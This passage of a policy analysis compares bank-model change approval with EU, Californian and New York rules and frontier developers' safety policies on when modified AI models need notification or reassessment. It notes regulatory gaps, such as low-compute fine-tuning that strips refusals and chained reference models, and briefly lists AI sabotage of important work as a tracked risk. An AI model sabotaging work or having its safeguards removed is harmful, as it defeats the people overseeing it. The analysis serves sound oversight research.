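The system's main problem so far has been that too many changes needed approval. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises just over 100 of the euro area's biggest banks, conducted 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025. Banks' requests for first approvals or material changes triggered more than 90% of them, according to the ECB (2026). The EBA acknowledges that these requests determined what supervisors worked on and left them too little capacity to investigate weaknesses they had found themselves.

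Banks told the EBA that approval had sometimes taken several years. Koranyi reports in *ECB to speed up approval of banks capital risk model changes* that banks might have to run the old and new models side by side while they wait. The EBA agrees that the queue for approval delayed repairs to faulty models, though banks also have an interest in complaining, since a delay can postpone a cut in the capital they must hold.

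The workload may have been unusually heavy, because the EBA reviewed investigations from 2022 to 2024, when many banks were reworking their models under an EU repair programme. The EBA expects future changes to be more routine. The figures measure only workload, not how many bad models the approval process stopped.

Some banks also complained about the rules for minor changes. They wanted lighter treatment for updates that only add another year of data, and warned that the rules might deter them from using machine learning. The EBA refused to exempt such updates because EU banking law requires notice of every change to a rating system. It also doubted that credit models need frequent updates, since credit risk isn't supposed to change quickly. It refused to exempt repairs ordered by the supervisor as well, but relaxed a proposal that would have made banks' internal validators review minor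 extensions more fully.

In March 2026 the ECB announced its own remedy. From 1 October 2026, a bank can start using a materially changed model soon after submitting a complete application, if its internal control function credibly confirms that the model complies with the rules. Until the ECB has investigated on site, it sets a floor at 98% of the current risk weights. In the €1.6 billion mortgage example, the bank could use the new model but count a fall of only about €0.4 billion. For extensions the floor is 100%, so the bank gets no reduction.

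This compromise lets the bank use a better model at once while removing most of the reward for an overly optimistic one. But the ECB can still make a bank wait in "sensitive cases", which the consultancy KPMG notes has no clear definition, and a later investigation might force the bank to reverse the change.

### A substitute for risk-weighted assets

An AI regulator that wanted to use percentage tests would need a number to apply them to. For the urgent-care software, the best number is probably the share of urgent cases it misses on a fixed set of test cases. Like risk-weighted assets, this share can be calculated before and after a change, and it rises when harm becomes more likely. Only increases would count towards the thresholds, so the firm could release a repair without delay. The regulator would also need to measure false alarms, because the firm could otherwise reduce missed cases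 by making the software send everyone to hospital.

The two tests used for banks would also work quite well for the software. Suppose it misses 4% of urgent cases, children account for 2% of those cases, and an update raises the missed share among children from 4% to 6%. The overall share rises only from 4% to 4.04%. A test of the whole product probably wouldn't detect this change, but a separate test for each patient group would show that the risk to children had risen by half.

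The percentages themselves would not carry over to AI. A bank can apply both versions of a model to every loan on its books, while an AI firm has to estimate error rates from a sample. With a few thousand test cases, it couldn't reliably distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 4.04%.

Changes to general-purpose AI models are harder to sort by size, because nobody has a common unit for harms as different as cyberattacks and bad medical advice. Bank supervisors can also check a bank's estimates against loans that have defaulted or been repaid, but there is no such record for a rare catastrophe before it happens. A regulator could set a separate test-score threshold for each dangerous ability, but it would have to choose the tests and stop developers from tuning their models to them. It would also need a list of changes that developers must report whatever the scores, such as a new underlying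 model or access to new tools, for the same reason the EBA kept its list.

The urgent-care firm could adopt an equivalent of the ECB's floor without having to find a perfect number. It could release a new language model immediately, but keep as many nurses checking the model's advice as before until the regulator had examined the model.

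## When a modified general-purpose AI model must be notified or reported

The firm with the urgent-care software probably pays a large developer for its language model rather than training its own. Thousands of other firms may use the same model for different things. Such a model has no single intended purpose, and CERRE points out that general-purpose systems also lack an initial conformity assessment, which is the baseline in the EU's rule for high-risk AI systems. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have instead relied largely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

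### The two-week notice in the EU

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes only with the most capable models. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets this condition, or after it becomes known that it will, according to the Commission's official copy of the amended *Article 52*.

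Because nobody can test a model before it exists, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 operations in total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count these operations. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A developer has to reserve computing power before it starts a large training run, so it can estimate the total beforehand. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks for notifying the Commission start then, perhaps months before there is a model to examine. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must track the model's actual and expected compute throughout its life. The notice gives the estimate to two significant digits and explains how it was made. The Commission accepts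 a 30% margin of error, so a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

The provider can argue in its notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, although it can't rely on its safeguards to show this. If the Commission agrees, the model is no longer classified as having systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. This second notice works much like the rules for devices and banks, with changes measured against the facts the Commission accepted.

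Keeping a model in-house doesn't necessarily exempt its developer from these obligations, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it provides to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

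### Later training by the same provider

Developers usually keep training a model after its release. The Commission treats all later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which the model learns its general abilities from a huge amount of data.

The count of operations also continues through fine-tuning, so splitting the work into smaller rounds does not avoid notification. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and then fine-tunes it repeatedly, using 3 × 10^23 each time. The fourth round brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, so the provider must notify the Commission even though each round added only about 3% of the original training compute.

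Once the model has crossed the threshold, however, its provider can add more computation without a second notice under Article 52. For example, a provider whose model took 3 × 10^25 operations can add another 2 × 10^25. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms that further development by the original provider never produces a new model. Only a new large pre-training run produces one, and that model needs its own notice if it meets the condition.

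Under Article 52, the Commission therefore learns that a powerful model exists but little about what happens to it afterwards. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. Providers of other general-purpose models must generally keep their technical documentation up to date and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Open-source models can be exempt. So when providers update an ordinary model, they usually have to revise its documentation but don't have to notify the Commission.

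### The one-third rule for other firms

A firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third as much compute as was used to train the original model.

For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that line is 10^25:

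| Who trains the model further | Operations added | Share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original provider | 2 × 10^25 | 67% | Same model, no new Article 52 notice |
| Another firm | 0.9 × 10^25 | 30% | The firm doesn't become a provider |
| Another firm | 1.1 × 10^25 | 37% | The firm becomes a provider and must notify the Commission |

The firm in the last row has to notify because the original model was already in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission presumes that the modified model belongs there too. The firm takes on all the duties of that class. If the original had been an ordinary general-purpose model, the firm's main duties would have been to document its modification and the data it used.

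The rules differ between the first and third rows because the original provider already has to assess its own model continuously, but can't reasonably foresee how another firm's large modification will alter the risks. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed number would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

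Very few firms will come near the threshold. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights and the urgent-care firm fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so this fine-tuning would take 6 × 10^19 operations. To reach 10^25, the firm would need about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that firms become providers this way "only in exceptional circumstances", and in the guidelines it calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

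It isn't always obvious who made a modification, because many customers fine-tune a model on its developer's servers and never hold a copy of the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and may treat control over the weights as the deciding factor. Some customers' fine-tuning could therefore count as a modification by the developer.

#### When the original figure is unknown

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. A modifier that has no reasonable way to know or estimate the figure must use a substitute:

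- for a systemic-risk model, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because 10^23 is the Commission's usual threshold for calling a model general-purpose at all

The substitute threshold is cautious. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold for a modifier that doesn't know this is a third of the threshold for one that does. A firm that adds 5 × 10^24 operations becomes a provider, with a provider's obligations, if the original developer kept its figure secret, but not if the developer published it.

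#### When several modifications follow one another

The guidelines contain no rule for adding successive modifications together. Suppose a firm modifies the 3 × 10^25 model twice, using 6 × 10^24 operations each time. Each modification uses 20% of the original compute, and together they use 40%. The better reading is that the two should be added together, because the one-third figure is only an indication of a significant change, and a model that one firm changes in two steps has changed just as much as if the firm had done it in one. But the guidelines do not explicitly forbid counting them separately.

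The rule is harder to apply when several firms modify a model in turn. If each firm treats the version it received as the "original model", the threshold rises with every modification. Three firms in a row could each add a third of the compute already used, raising the total from 3 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25, then 5.3 × 10^25, then 7.1 × 10^25. The total would more than double without any of them becoming a provider. European banks' thresholds have the same weakness.

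There is also a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another firm adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, because the Commission counts the compute behind inherited weights. If the original provider had done this extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. But the other firm added only 22%, so under the compute criterion it isn't a provider and doesn't have to notify. The Commission could still find the change significant if it learned of it.

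### The Code of Practice: triggers based on effects

The more demanding rules about change for providers of systemic-risk models are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Providers that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. Those that don't sign have to show this some other way, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications.

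#### Lighter evaluations

Under Measure 1.2, a developer must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout the model's life. These may be automated and needn't meet the Code's full testing standards. The developer chooses the trigger points and can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer) or affordances (what the model's setting lets it do, such as use tools).

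A developer might choose to test every three months and whenever it gives the model a new tool. It must describe and justify this choice in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives in full within five business days after the framework is confirmed. If a light test gives worrying results, the developer must broaden the assessment or carry out a full one.

#### Updating the Model Report

Before releasing a model, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why it considers the systemic risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

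| Ground for an update | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| A condition named in the report has come true | The developer wrote that its reasoning would fail if the model could do a certain task, and now it can |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially | Further training, additional tools or more inference compute |
| Its use has changed materially | Customers have built it into a new kind of system |
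| A serious incident or near miss has occurred | It involved this model or a similar one |
| The evidence has weakened | A better test suggests that the old assessment was materially wrong |

The Code uses an argument about safety as its baseline, and several of its triggers can apply when nobody has changed the model. It therefore covers unexpected abilities, such as a coding model's skill at breaking into computers, which a duty to report planned departures, like the one for banks, could miss.

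Providers of high-risk systems have an incentive to foresee as much as possible, but the first ground gives developers under the Code the opposite incentive. A developer must list the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would fail, and each one becomes a trigger for an update. A developer that wants few updates will therefore list few of them. The general test still applies to conditions it leaves out, but an outsider will find it harder to prove that an unlisted event was material.

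If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish that report and a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, but Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. A developer that releases a model update every two weeks can't fit a 20-day evaluation into its cycle, so it has a strong reason to decide that an update isn't material.

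The developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to read why the changed model is safe before putting the model into use. It must give the office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the report. If the developer is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days.

As with high-risk systems, it is unclear whether a trial on live users counts as a release. Developers of general-purpose models also put new versions on public comparison sites such as LMArena or give selected customers a private preview. The AI Act has a regulated route for testing high-risk systems in the real world, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. If a trial on live users counts as making the change available on the market, the developer must report the change before the trial.

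#### The six-month update

A developer must also send an updated report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. Even if a developer made twenty small changes, none of which materially undermined its justification, it would still have to examine their combined effect for the six-month update.

The developer can skip the update in three cases: nothing relevant about the model has changed since the last report, a more capable model is less than a month from release, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

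#### Models similar to an assessed one

The last exception depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have passed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report. The developer must also know the reference model well, which is presumed under the Code if the developer built it. A model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without that assessment and report, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

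The newer model qualifies for a given risk if it passes three tests:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. No known difference between the models, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, would foreseeably increase the risk materially.

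A new model trained from scratch can qualify even though it isn't derived from the reference model. A fine-tuned copy of the reference may fail because it has lost its safeguards. This is sensible, since a model's origin is a poor guide to what it can do. The developer of a qualifying model doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk.

The second test has an exception for minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, which can let small gains accumulate across models. Suppose the reference model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and each new model solves one percentage point more. If the developer always compares with the first model, the fifth successor is 5 points above it, which is hard to call minor. If each successor becomes the next reference, each comparison shows a gain of only 1 point. The Code doesn't clearly rule this out, because a reference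 must have "completed" the full assessment and it is debatable whether a model that used the exemptions has done so. Chains of 510(k) devices raise the same problem.

If a reference model loses its status, for example because of a serious incident, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is outside the law, but it becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another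 8 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers publish the report on their own websites, often as part of the document that accompanies a new model, and needn't send it to a regulator.

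SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so each one sets its own threshold. The framework resembles the business plan of a new US bank, except that no regulator approves it. The developer must follow what it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But a vague definition would carry little legal risk, so the rule's effect depends largely on whether journalists, researchers and competitors read these frameworks and complain.

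METR, a research group that tests AI models, drew on both the EU Code and SB 53 in writing its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer. A single framework can probably serve both. If so, a developer could define California's "substantial" changes as those that are "material" under the Code.

Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to the office. This duty applies whether or not a model has changed. It can cover a model that the developer keeps improving and using for its own research long before release, when a rule based on publication would not yet require any disclosure.

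SB 53 mostly doesn't cover firms that modify someone else's model. Its definition of a developer refers to the compute that the person has used or intends to use, so a company that lightly fine-tunes a frontier model probably isn't covered.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law, including the 10^26 threshold, and it takes effect in January 2027. The Act gives an office in the state's Department of Financial Services a role in oversight and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. This duty applies to incidents rather than modifications, although an incident may well reveal a modification.

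### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

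The treatment of modified models would matter most under the MONITOR Act. In California, a developer that calls a new version a minor update avoids publishing a report. If release required approval, a developer that did the same might avoid a wait of weeks or months, so the temptation to call a version minor would be far greater. Evaluators inside the company could see changes as engineers made them, so the regulator would depend less on the company's decision to report.

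### What compute measures well, and what it misses

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before the model exists, whereas a test score comes too late to give a regulator notice of a training run. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which an inspector can check against records of chip use. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities but the most suitable one available for now.

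The count leaves out more than one might expect. Under the guidelines, these are the rules for the EU's 10^25 line:

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards after selecting the best | Yes |
| Training a larger model in order to distil it into this one | No |
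| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety testing | No |
| Experiments that teach engineers a more efficient method | No |

Excluding safety tests is clearly right, since counting them would penalise developers for testing more. Excluding distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, is a bigger concern. Suppose a firm has the 100-billion-weight model write 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 4 × 10^23 operations, and trains a 10-billion-weight model on them, which takes about 1.2 × 10^23. The total is roughly 5% of the EU's threshold, although the small model has learned from one that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. New York's legislature addressed this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

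Fine-tuning that uses little compute also falls below the threshold. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it originally, because the knowledge is already in the model and the firm only has to change how it responds. In the example of the 3 × 10^25 model, the urgent-care firm's fine-tuning fell short of the one-third threshold by a factor of more than 160,000. No plausible change to the fraction would close that gap. A threshold low enough to catch the removal of safeguards would also catch almost everyone who adapts a model to a dialect or a company's writing style.

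Giving a model new tools or more time to reason before answering can make it much more capable without adding to its training compute. Training methods also improve, so each year a developer can get more capability from the same number of operations. Some companies adjust for this in their own policies by using "effective compute".

The compute threshold also catches too many models. The Code's chairs drafted it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. They urge the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026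 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

Raising the threshold would also raise the limit for modifiers who don't know how much compute was used to train the original model, because that limit is a third of the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, these modifiers could add up to 3.3 × 10^25 operations to a systemic-risk model before becoming providers, more than was used to train the model in the example.

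Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which developers a regulator should watch, but a poor one for deciding which of their changes should be reported. The EU uses compute to decide which original providers to watch, and those that sign the Code then accept reporting triggers based on what a change does. For other firms, the Commission uses compute to decide which changes must be reported, and the rule is weakest there.

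### Who should answer for changes made downstream

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung examine firms that modify other developers' models. They argue that these downstream developers can increase a model's risks by making it more capable or weakening its safeguards, which can undo what the law achieved with the original developer. But downstream developers are numerous and varied, so regulating them directly would be hard to enforce and could stifle harmless work. The paper recommends voluntary guidance for them and binding rules that make the original developers reduce the risk of dangerous modifications. It says regulators should impose duties directly on downstream developers only if the need becomes clear, and it gives criteria for selecting a subset to regulate.

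This argument is persuasive where the original developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The developer can see each fine-tuning job, refuse some of them and test the results, and the regulator has to deal with only a handful of companies. The developer could also be required to tell the AI Office about any customer's modification that removed safeguards or raised a dangerous capability, however little compute the customer used.

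This argument is much less persuasive for models whose weights anyone can download. After release, the developer can't see who modifies the model or take it back. It can only test beforehand how easily others could make the model dangerous, and withhold the weights if that would be too easy. The Code partly addresses this by requiring safeguards to be robust against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, as appropriate to how the developer releases the model.

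For downloaded models, it would help to add a second notification trigger alongside the one-third rule. It could require a firm that offers a modified version to the public to notify the AI Office if the firm knowingly removed safeguards against a systemic risk, or if its own tests showed a marked rise in a dangerous capability. Most firms that adapt a model for ordinary business would have nothing to report. Neither rule would stop someone who removes a model's safeguards and posts it anonymously.

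## What triggers a new assessment in AI companies' own safety policies

The largest AI developers have also written their own rules about when a changed model needs a new assessment. Most of these rules call for an internal test or a published report, so a developer can follow its policy without telling a government about a change. METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had one.

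The policies deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon. The urgent-care firm would want to know if a new version of a model started to miss urgent cases, but these policies wouldn't require the developer to test for that.

### Promises to tell a government

The clearest promise was in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which committed the company to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the company's basic standard. This trigger depended on how dangerous the model had become, regardless of how small the latest change was. Anthropic also expected to share test details with a US government body if it withheld a model from public release.

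Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer includes this voluntary promise. Anthropic must still send California whatever SB 53 requires, and it now handles its legal duties in separate documents.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a weaker commitment. The company "aims" to share information with government authorities if a model has reached one of its critical capability levels, the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety, and sharing would help keep frontier AI safe. A model that reaches a critical level but has safeguards the company considers adequate doesn't meet these conditions.

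OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to checking whether the law requires it to report an incident, and to sending the authorities what they need by the deadline. The company also considers whether other outreach is advisable. None of the three companies currently promises to tell a government that it has changed a model, beyond what the law or the EU's Code of Practice requires.

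### Anthropic's trigger before 2026

Anthropic's first policy (2023) committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safety measures. Keeping this commitment required testing often enough to notice in time, so the company planned new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to account for fine-tuning and new tools. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months.

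By version 2.2, the process had two stages. Anthropic first asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- the model's results on automated tests in risky fields showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated

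If neither condition applied, Anthropic did not have to test further, although its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a full assessment. The company aimed to finish a full assessment within about a month. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was still far enough below the danger thresholds.

This was a good rule for small changes that add up, because the baseline stayed fixed until the next full assessment. If three successive models each improved effective compute by a factor of 1.6, none would come near fourfold by itself, but together they would reach 4.1, so the third would need a full assessment. Anthropic had no metric for some other improvements, such as better prompts and software that lets a model work through long tasks, so it covered these with the six-month condition, which counted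 calendar time.

### How developers estimate effective compute

Effective compute expresses a model's performance as an amount of computation. Anthropic defined a K-fold rise in effective compute as an improvement equal to training the older model with K times as much compute. To estimate K, a team takes a curve showing how test results have improved with compute and finds the point that matches the new model's score.

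Suppose an older model fails 40% of a set of coding tasks, and past models suggest that each doubling of compute cuts the failure rate by a tenth. One doubling would lower it to 36% and another to 32.4%. If the new model fails 32.4% of the tasks, its effective compute is four times the old model's, even if better algorithms meant that the developer only doubled the actual compute. In general, if each doubling cuts the failure rate by a fraction r, then

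K = 2^n, where n = ln(new failure rate ÷ old failure rate) ÷ ln(1 − r).

Two careful teams can get different answers from the same pair of models. They may choose different tests, or fit slightly different curves to the older results. The figures here are invented:

| Test | Old and new failure rate | Assumed cut per doubling | Effective compute | Full assessment at fourfold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
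| Coding | 40% and 32.4% | 8% | 5.8 times | Yes |
| Coding | 40% and 32.4% | 10% | 4.0 times | Yes |
| Coding | 40% and 32.4% | 12% | 3.1 times | No |
| Science questions | 50% and 43% | 10% | 2.7 times | No |

Anthropic planned to combine several sets of tests, such as coding and science, and weight each one. Teams can also choose different weights. The company called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

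Teams can also disagree about which improvements to include. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that between about 2018 and May 2024 the compute used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. More efficient algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training run another factor of 3, though Anthropic called the last figure an informal estimate. Multiplied together, they come to about 35. At those rates, the time it takes to reach a fourfold rise depends heavily on what a team counts:

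| What the team counts | Growth per year | Time to a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 4.2 times | 12 months |
| Training compute and better algorithms | 11.8 times | 7 months |
| Both, plus improvements after the main training run | 35 times | 5 months |

Other developers chose different multiples. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a target of testing at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its measure combined model size, the amount of training data, algorithmic progress and compute. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold rise corresponded to a model only 2 to 2.5 times as large. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, used a twofold rise. At the growth rate in the middle row, OpenAI would have tested about every three and a half months. Google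 DeepMind's sixfold rise would have taken about nine months, so its three-month limit would have come first. Neither company was necessarily more careful, because they may have measured different things.

### Why the companies moved away from fixed multiples

Testing at fixed intervals is safe only if a model that passes one test can't become dangerous before the next. The tests therefore need to flag a model while it is still at least one interval away from being dangerous. Google DeepMind meant to design tests that would flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a critical capability level.

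Anthropic tried to do something similar but couldn't. Anthropic (2026), the company's public log of changes to its policy, acknowledges in a review of the policy's first year that the company's tests in one field weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin it had promised. Its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions. Some of its other tests left out basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk.

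Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. It said the delay had produced better tests, and that the three-month interval between rounds had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. It therefore doubled the interval to six months.

Anthropic gave broader reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. According to the current version, the danger to society depends on several developers, and if one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore replaced fixed lists of safeguards with written arguments about risk, and the fourfold trigger with regular reports.

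Critics thought the policy became less disciplined when it dropped fixed tests. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the 2024 version, one critic objected that employees now designed the tests as they went along and sent the results to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model. The research centre GovAI took a milder view of the 2026 rewrite. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI welcomes the regular reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account of itself, and it worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

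The fourfold rule gave outsiders less protection than it seemed to, though critics are right that a company has more room for judgement without a number. Nobody outside Anthropic could calculate a model's effective compute, and the company could have chosen the tests and the curve. Outsiders can check a deadline much more easily. Anthropic could tell that its tests were three days late, but a team that estimated a 3.1-fold increase when another would have estimated 4.0 might never have known that it had missed an assessment.

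### What prompts a report from Anthropic now

Section 3.1 of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It includes every model publicly available on that date. It also includes models used only inside the company if Anthropic has determined that they could pose significantly greater risks than models in an earlier report, either by sabotaging important work or by automating AI research. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

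A new release doesn't in itself require a Risk Report. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

- It releases a model to the public and determines that the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The risks that count are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research significantly greater than those of every model it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

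The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the internal model, not when its staff start using the model. If the company took three months to reach that conclusion, it could publish four months after the model went into use and still be on time.

Once a company analyzes a new model in a system card, the document that describes the model's tests, that model becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison. A company could therefore release five models, each slightly more capable than the one before, and none would require an update between reports. The strongest feature of the new system is the regular report, which limits this drift by covering all five models within months, whether or not anyone thought a particular step was significant.

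Changes to safeguards can take longer to become public. Anthropic commits to either keeping the precautions it describes in a Risk Report or reporting noteworthy departures from them, generally in a later Risk Report. Suppose it loosened a filter the day after the date that a report covers. That report might come out a month later without mentioning the change, and the next might follow six months after that, so the public could wait seven months to learn of it. Under the 2025 policy the public might never have learned of it, but seven months is still a long time for a product that changes every two weeks.

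Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide how to act on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on its policy, must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being just as risky. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research on the scale the policy describes and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

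About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover the substance of Anthropic's decisions. A reviewer could easily establish that a report was late, but would find it much harder to show that Anthropic should have called a model "significantly more capable".

### OpenAI's move from a multiple to a scope clause

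OpenAI dropped its twofold compute trigger in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. That version applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold the company's existing safeguards don't address. Examples include a new frontier model, an unexpectedly capable smaller update, and a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The clause covers more kinds of change than a compute multiple does, since letting customers fine-tune a model adds nothing to its training compute. But OpenAI has to decide what is plausible before it tests anything.

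OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), it shows how the company's practices fit California's and the EU's requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update its Model Report if something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks, the same trigger as in the EU's Code of Practice.

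OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It adopts the Code's three exemptions but words one of them more loosely.

OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, whereas the Code's exemption applies only if nothing relevant about the model has changed. Suppose OpenAI connected an otherwise unchanged model to customers' email and bank accounts. The model could do more harm with that access, but on a plain reading OpenAI could skip the six-month update because the model's capabilities were the same. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it concluded that the new connections had materially undermined its case for safety. But the six-month update is most useful when a company hasn't noticed such a problem, and OpenAI's exemption weakens it in that situation.

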